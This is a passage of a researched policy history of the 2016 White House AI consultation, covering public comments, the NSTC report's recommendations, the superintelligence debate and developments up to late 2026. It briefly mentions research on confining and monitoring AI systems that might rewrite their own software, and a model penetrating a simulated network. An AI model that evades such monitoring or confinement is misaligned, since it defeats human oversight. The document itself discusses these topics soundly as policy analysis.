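The association gave an example of how regulators can test a statistical method, a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study of the credit scores that car insurers use. The agency found that the scores predicted risk and were not just a substitute for race, and that no other model predicted as well while doing less harm. The scores would therefore probably pass the legal test, even though protected groups had lower scores and paid more. The association admitted that many people still thought the scores unfair, that some states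 had banned them, and that the laws covered only certain industries.

Respondents also disagreed about how much companies should reveal. The Center for Data Innovation opposed forcing companies to publish their algorithms, because few people could understand them and the systems change as they learn. DataKind, a non-profit that finds volunteer data scientists for charities, feared that designers could avoid responsibility because computers seem impartial. It wanted the government to help set up ways to hold designers accountable.

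### Research money, data and weapons

Two scientific societies, the AAAI and the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that companies were hiring academics away from universities, and asked for long-term public funding. The AAAI thought large prizes could have a major impact but generally reward people who can already afford to compete, so it also wanted support for less traditional teams that wished to enter. A software engineer wanted a new standard format to replace the PDF, which machines read badly. OSTP released this comment in both a PDF and a machine-readable version.

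The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton complained that fear of "killer robots" could derail research that would help the American military. Pasquale wanted to stop unproductive arms races in military and financial AI. Vallor listed lethal robots among the systems that most needed effective human oversight.

### Did the commenters oppose regulation?

In October the National Science and Technology Council reported a "general consensus" among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. It added that commenters considered the goals and structure of existing regulations sufficient and wanted agencies to adapt them where necessary. The Council did not say how many commenters held these views, and its footnote cites only a blog post by two OSTP officials.

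Many of the responses OSTP published fit this description. The Chamber of Commerce, Facebook, the Internet Association, the Application Developers Alliance and Engine, which represents startups, all opposed broad or burdensome new rules. The American Action Forum, a think tank, wanted regulators to act only after documenting actual harm to consumers, showing that neither existing rules nor any alternative could deal with it, and demonstrating that the benefits of a new rule would exceed its costs.

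Like the business groups, MIRI, which took superintelligence as seriously as any respondent, recommended "against broad regulatory interventions". It argued that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that the technology could do a lot of good in the near term. It preferred technical research on safety and, in the long term, incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing each other.

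Other respondents wanted new laws. Respondent 14 thought privately owned AI was a danger to democracy and asked the government to "legislate AI tech into public domain". Respondent 20 wanted AI to be a regulated household utility, like water or gas, and wanted a ban on using it to spy on citizens. Respondent 26 wanted a legal requirement that people be able to switch off autonomous software, and independent testing of the kind that Underwriters Laboratories does for household appliances. Pasquale said regulators had a vital role in holding back automation that "controls, stigmatizes, and cheats innocent people". The AAAI asked legislatures to pass some "reasonable statutes", because it thought making law one court case at a time would produce bad results.

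The AAAI opposed a single law for the whole field but wanted new laws for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Its position therefore fits the first half of the council's statement, that commenters opposed broad regulation, but not the second, that they thought existing rules were enough. Booz Allen Hamilton is harder to classify because it rejected a complex regulatory system, yet suggested approval procedures for AI research like those for experiments on people, which could have been a very broad control on research. The first half of the statement is plausible as a description of the main tendency, but the second is too strong, since several commenters clearly thought existing rules were not enough.

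The responses were not independent, so a count would have helped less than it seems. Some of the apparent agreement may be a few organisations repeating each other. Facebook belonged to the Internet Association, and both quoted an estimate, from a study Facebook had commissioned, that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the world economy over ten years. The Chamber of Commerce and Engine both wrote that AI was "well covered" by existing laws.

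Respondents who wrote only about data sets or university funding expressed no opinion on regulation and should not be counted on either side. Those who replied had also chosen to do so, and they had to hear of a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and respond within 25 days. Trade associations, unlike most truck drivers, employ staff to watch for such notices. The responses are good evidence of which arguments officials had received before they wrote their report, and of who made them, but very poor evidence of how common any opinion was. The truck driver's warning and the paper from the Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, each count as one response, and neither shows how many drivers or businesses agreed.

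## What reached the reports, and what happened afterwards

According to Garris's dates, the interagency subcommittee drafted the October report between May and September 2016. All five workshops and the whole comment period fell within those months, so officials began writing before the public had finished giving its views.

### Who wrote the three reports

The October report contains 23 recommendations. The NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred. In their covering letter, Holdren and Megan Smith wrote that the report "follows" the workshops and the request for information, but that word does not show whether the report used anything from them.

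A separate task force wrote the accompanying research plan. The subcommittee ordered the plan on 15 June, twelve days before OSTP asked the public for comments. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation led the task force with Jason Matheny of IARPA, who spoke in Pittsburgh that month. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) lists the request for information as one of its sources, along with federal agencies, public meetings, published research and a survey of agencies that fund computing research.

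The task force set seven priorities for federal research: long-term work, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and social implications, safety and security, shared data sets, standards and benchmarks, and a better understanding of the research workforce. It made two modest formal recommendations, that agencies develop a framework for carrying out the plan and that the government study the workforce. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), which had co-hosted the Washington workshop, noted that the plan "received less press" than its companion report.

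Recommendation 15 of the October report called for a further study of jobs by the end of the year. Staff from five White House offices, including OSTP and the Council of Economic Advisers, produced it on 20 December as the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). They gave the consultation more credit than the other two groups had, writing that their analysis and recommendations "draw on insights learned" during the initiative.

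Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. For comparison, the staff noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. They thought the economy could handle change on this scale unless it came too fast or was concentrated in a few occupations whose workers would find it hard to move to other work. Truck driving, Respondent 15's job, could be one of those occupations.

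The threatened jobs were mostly low-paid, so the staff expected automation to hold down wages at the bottom and widen inequality. They proposed investing in AI, educating and training workers, and strengthening the safety net, with new programmes such as wage insurance. Furman had argued for much of this in New York, and he was one of the five officials who signed the December report, so the similarity is weak evidence of public influence.

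### What the October report took from the consultation

The October report attributes several of its points to a specific workshop, speaker or comment. For other points, the only evidence of a link is their resemblance to what people said at the workshops or submitted as comments. This evidence is weaker because many of the same people were making the same arguments in published papers, and officials had started with views of their own.

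The National Science and Technology Council wrote that a "common theme" in Pittsburgh was the need to connect AI with safety engineering, an older field whose practitioners have learned from aircraft, power plants and bridges how to manage risk and make a case that something is safe. In the Council's account, engineering fields usually begin with talented amateurs working by intuition, then pass to skilled practitioners who follow rules of thumb and make things for sale, and eventually to trained professionals who rely on established theory. Parts of machine learning were still closer to a craft. Recommendation 19 therefore asks AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

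In its written response, the AAAI had asked for a discipline with almost exactly that name. The council did not cite the response, so the similarity does not show that the AAAI influenced the recommendation. But the AAAI wanted the government to fund the new discipline, whereas Recommendation 19 does not call for any government action.

The recommendations on monitoring owe more to the consultation. At the workshops and the meetings around them, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was getting close. The council recorded three types of answer:

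- A single system takes on a wider and wider range of loosely structured tasks. The example was the housecleaning robot.
- One method does work that used to need several different ones.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to pick up others faster. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

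Recommendation 10 was that the subcommittee should watch for such milestones, update the list and report to senior officials. Under Recommendation 11, the monitoring would also cover other countries, and under Recommendation 12, companies would tell the government if a milestone was likely soon. Huw Price had wanted a permanent body with a long-term remit, but the council gave the job to a subcommittee whose charter would expire in less than ten months.

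The workshops also influenced the passages about bias. Speakers often cited the risk scores that some American judges used in sentencing and bail hearings. On 23 May, the day before the Seattle workshop, the investigative news organisation ProPublica had published evidence that one such tool was racially biased. Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should test whether systems that help them make important decisions about individuals are effective and fair. Recommendation 17 covers state and local governments, which run most courts and police forces, through the terms of federal grants. Neither would give Calo's imaginary traveller on the no-fly list a way to appeal. The administration had already written about algorithms and civil rights, so the speakers probably strengthened an existing concern.

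The council also used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain how unbiased developers can build a biased system. Suppose a company trains a model to spot false names. The model may learn that a first name that appears only once in the data is probably made up, a useful rule for most of the population. But people from a small ethnic group with its own names will often have such a first name, and the model will wrongly flag them. This can happen even if the data represent the population accurately.

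As a remedy, the council offered Andrew Moore's advice in Pittsburgh to list the possible bad outcomes and build a test for each. The council described a photo-captioning program that did well on most photographs but labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". A test aimed at faces might have caught that. Moore's method still depends on somebody thinking of the outcome beforehand, so it does not cover the unforeseen failures that Horvitz discussed in his talk.

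The best-documented input is Furman's speech. The council quoted it in arguing for more research funding, and cited it for an analysis by his own office, which found that even doubling or tripling research spending across all fields would benefit the country. Companies do too little basic research because they bear the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. In Recommendation 13, the council called for a steady increase in research funding, especially for basic and long-term work. The research plan cites the same speech for its assumptions about the future of AI. But Furman was the president's chief economist, speaking at a White House workshop, so the White House was quoting one of its own officials.

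The written comments are less visible in the reports. The council cited only two of the 161 by name, from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, in a footnote on who had raised concerns about lethal autonomous weapons. In Recommendation 23, it asked the government to complete a single policy on autonomous weapons, which officials were already drafting. The council also reported that many commenters had discussed the lack of diversity in the AI workforce, and it proposed studying the problem in Recommendation 14. Recommendation 2, on releasing government data for training AI, fits what some commenters wrote about data sets, but OSTP had listed that topic before anyone replied.

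### The argument about superintelligence

In October the administration gave its view of the fears that Felten had left out in May. The Committee on Technology judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with existing privacy, security and safety problems while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Amodei had taken a similar position in Pittsburgh, though the committee did not credit him.

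The argument is strongest on regulation. MIRI believed in the danger but still advised against broad rules, so in 2016 a believer and a sceptic could support the same policy.

The committee's argument that people who fear superintelligence and people who dismiss it should support the same policy is weaker when applied to research funding. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to fund research on controlling it. Someone who fears it would want a great deal of that research, and might hesitate over Recommendation 13, because more funding for AI in general could also bring superintelligence closer. The committee avoided this conflict by including some long-term research in the shared policy, which is a concession to the worried side. Yet none of its 23 recommendations is specifically for research on controlling superintelligence.

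The research plan does. Its authors wrote that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software in substantial ways, and called for four kinds of safety research:

- systems that monitor themselves and check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, which Bostrom had also proposed in his response;
- frameworks of values that a self-modifying system provably cannot alter.

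This is a more serious treatment of the problem than anything in the better-known report.

The committee's argument also depends on having plenty of time. If general AI is decades away, the government can follow the shared policy now and change course when the milestones appear. With only a few years' warning, it might not be able to change course in time. Researchers had told the council that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity, and safety methods may take at least as long.

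Holdren and Smith wrote in their letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, and the report cited a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. But the research plan, published the same day, said there was "no general consensus" on when it would arrive, although most researchers thought it would take decades.

The October report's own evidence was less reassuring. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, four years after the end of Holdren and Smith's 20-year period. A footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. Another footnote cited a large review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is as much a reason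 to distrust "very unlikely" as to distrust predictions that general AI is near. In December the Executive Office of the President repeated the sentence almost unchanged, but replaced "very unlikely" with "unlikely" without explaining why.

MIRI was pleased with the October report and called the result "very promising". It welcomed the proposal to invest in research on longer-term capabilities, and noted that the council had cited one of MIRI's papers. It also quoted a Wired interview in which Obama described much the same approach. Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He imagined it arriving over three or five decades, if at all, leaving "our kids, or our grandkids" to work out what to do.

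Most critics were more concerned with AI systems already in use. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had both helped to organise workshops, argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Nature, October 2016) that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already at work in hospitals and courtrooms. There was no agreed method for measuring how such systems affected people over time. This is more a criticism of the field than of the council, which had given deployed systems far more space than superintelligence. But the testing for accuracy and fairness called for in Recommendation 16 is narrower than studying how a program changes a neighbourhood or a court.

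*Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2018) compared the October report with reports from about the same time by the European Parliament and a British House of Commons committee. It found that all three covered the ethical, social and economic issues adequately but lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy.

### The plan and the subcommittee under later presidents

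In 2018 the Trump administration asked the public how to update the Obama administration's research plan, and the AAAI responded again (Gil, 2018, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*). The government's disclaimer on the responses names both a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the old subcommittee, so the subcommittee had continued past the July 2017 end date in its charter. Garris had stayed on as its co-chair after Obama left office, and by then Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department, had joined him as co-chair.

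President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, and NITRD's update of the strategic plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), came out the same year. The Biden administration published another update in 2023. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, observed in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the plan had "always reflected the priorities of the administration".

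The second Trump administration held two consultations in 2025. One, for a general AI Action Plan, drew more than 10,000 comments. The officials who ran it had already settled the direction. According to NITRD, they wanted ideas for keeping America dominant in AI and for preventing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back. OSTP's 2016 request had raised the subject of law without suggesting an answer.

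The other consultation was for a new research plan. The National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* on 29 April 2025 and accepted replies until 29 May. In NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, officials asked how to rewrite the Biden version so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader in AI". They described the new plan, which is to cover the next three to five years, in the future tense. In August 2026, Stan wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may mean this plan.

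"Super intelligence", the term Felten had avoided, has since become official. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced "the era of super intelligence". The change of name does not show that any machine has met Bostrom's definition. The administration unveiled an accord with industry on the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

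### The 2016 forecasts in late 2026

Half of the 20 years have passed, so Holdren and Smith could still be right, but some of the people building the technology expect otherwise. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects general AI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the council's definition. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that his co-founder gave that estimate provisionally, though the phrase "Minimal AGI" suggests an easier target.

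Both men have an interest in the success of AI, and researchers in the field have a long record of predicting general AI too early. But if Hassabis is right, general AI will arrive by 2029, when the White House had called it very unlikely even by 2036, and Obama's own generation will have to deal with it.

The milestones are a better test because researchers chose them in advance. The one about unifying methods has largely been met. In 2016, a program that played Go could do nothing else. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened simulated company network without help. The same model could also control a simulated humanoid robot.

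Current language models can also do everything in the transfer learning example, from Chinese-to-French translation to Russian poetry. The researchers had imagined teaching a system one language pair and having the skill carry over, but developers train these models on text in all of the languages from the start. For a government watching for general AI, the range of tasks one model can do probably matters more than how it learned them.

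The housecleaning robot is the milestone with the least progress. The council had chosen this everyday chore as its example of broad ability, but machines became good at research mathematics first. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

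The warning that laboratories might become more secretive has also held up well. Companies now hold back some of their strongest systems. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. Outsiders could check the proof but not use the model. Governments that want to know what is coming need access before release. The British institute has had such access in at least one case, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes its tests on an unreleased Anthropic model. This is close to what the White House asked of American companies in Recommendation 12 ten years earlier.
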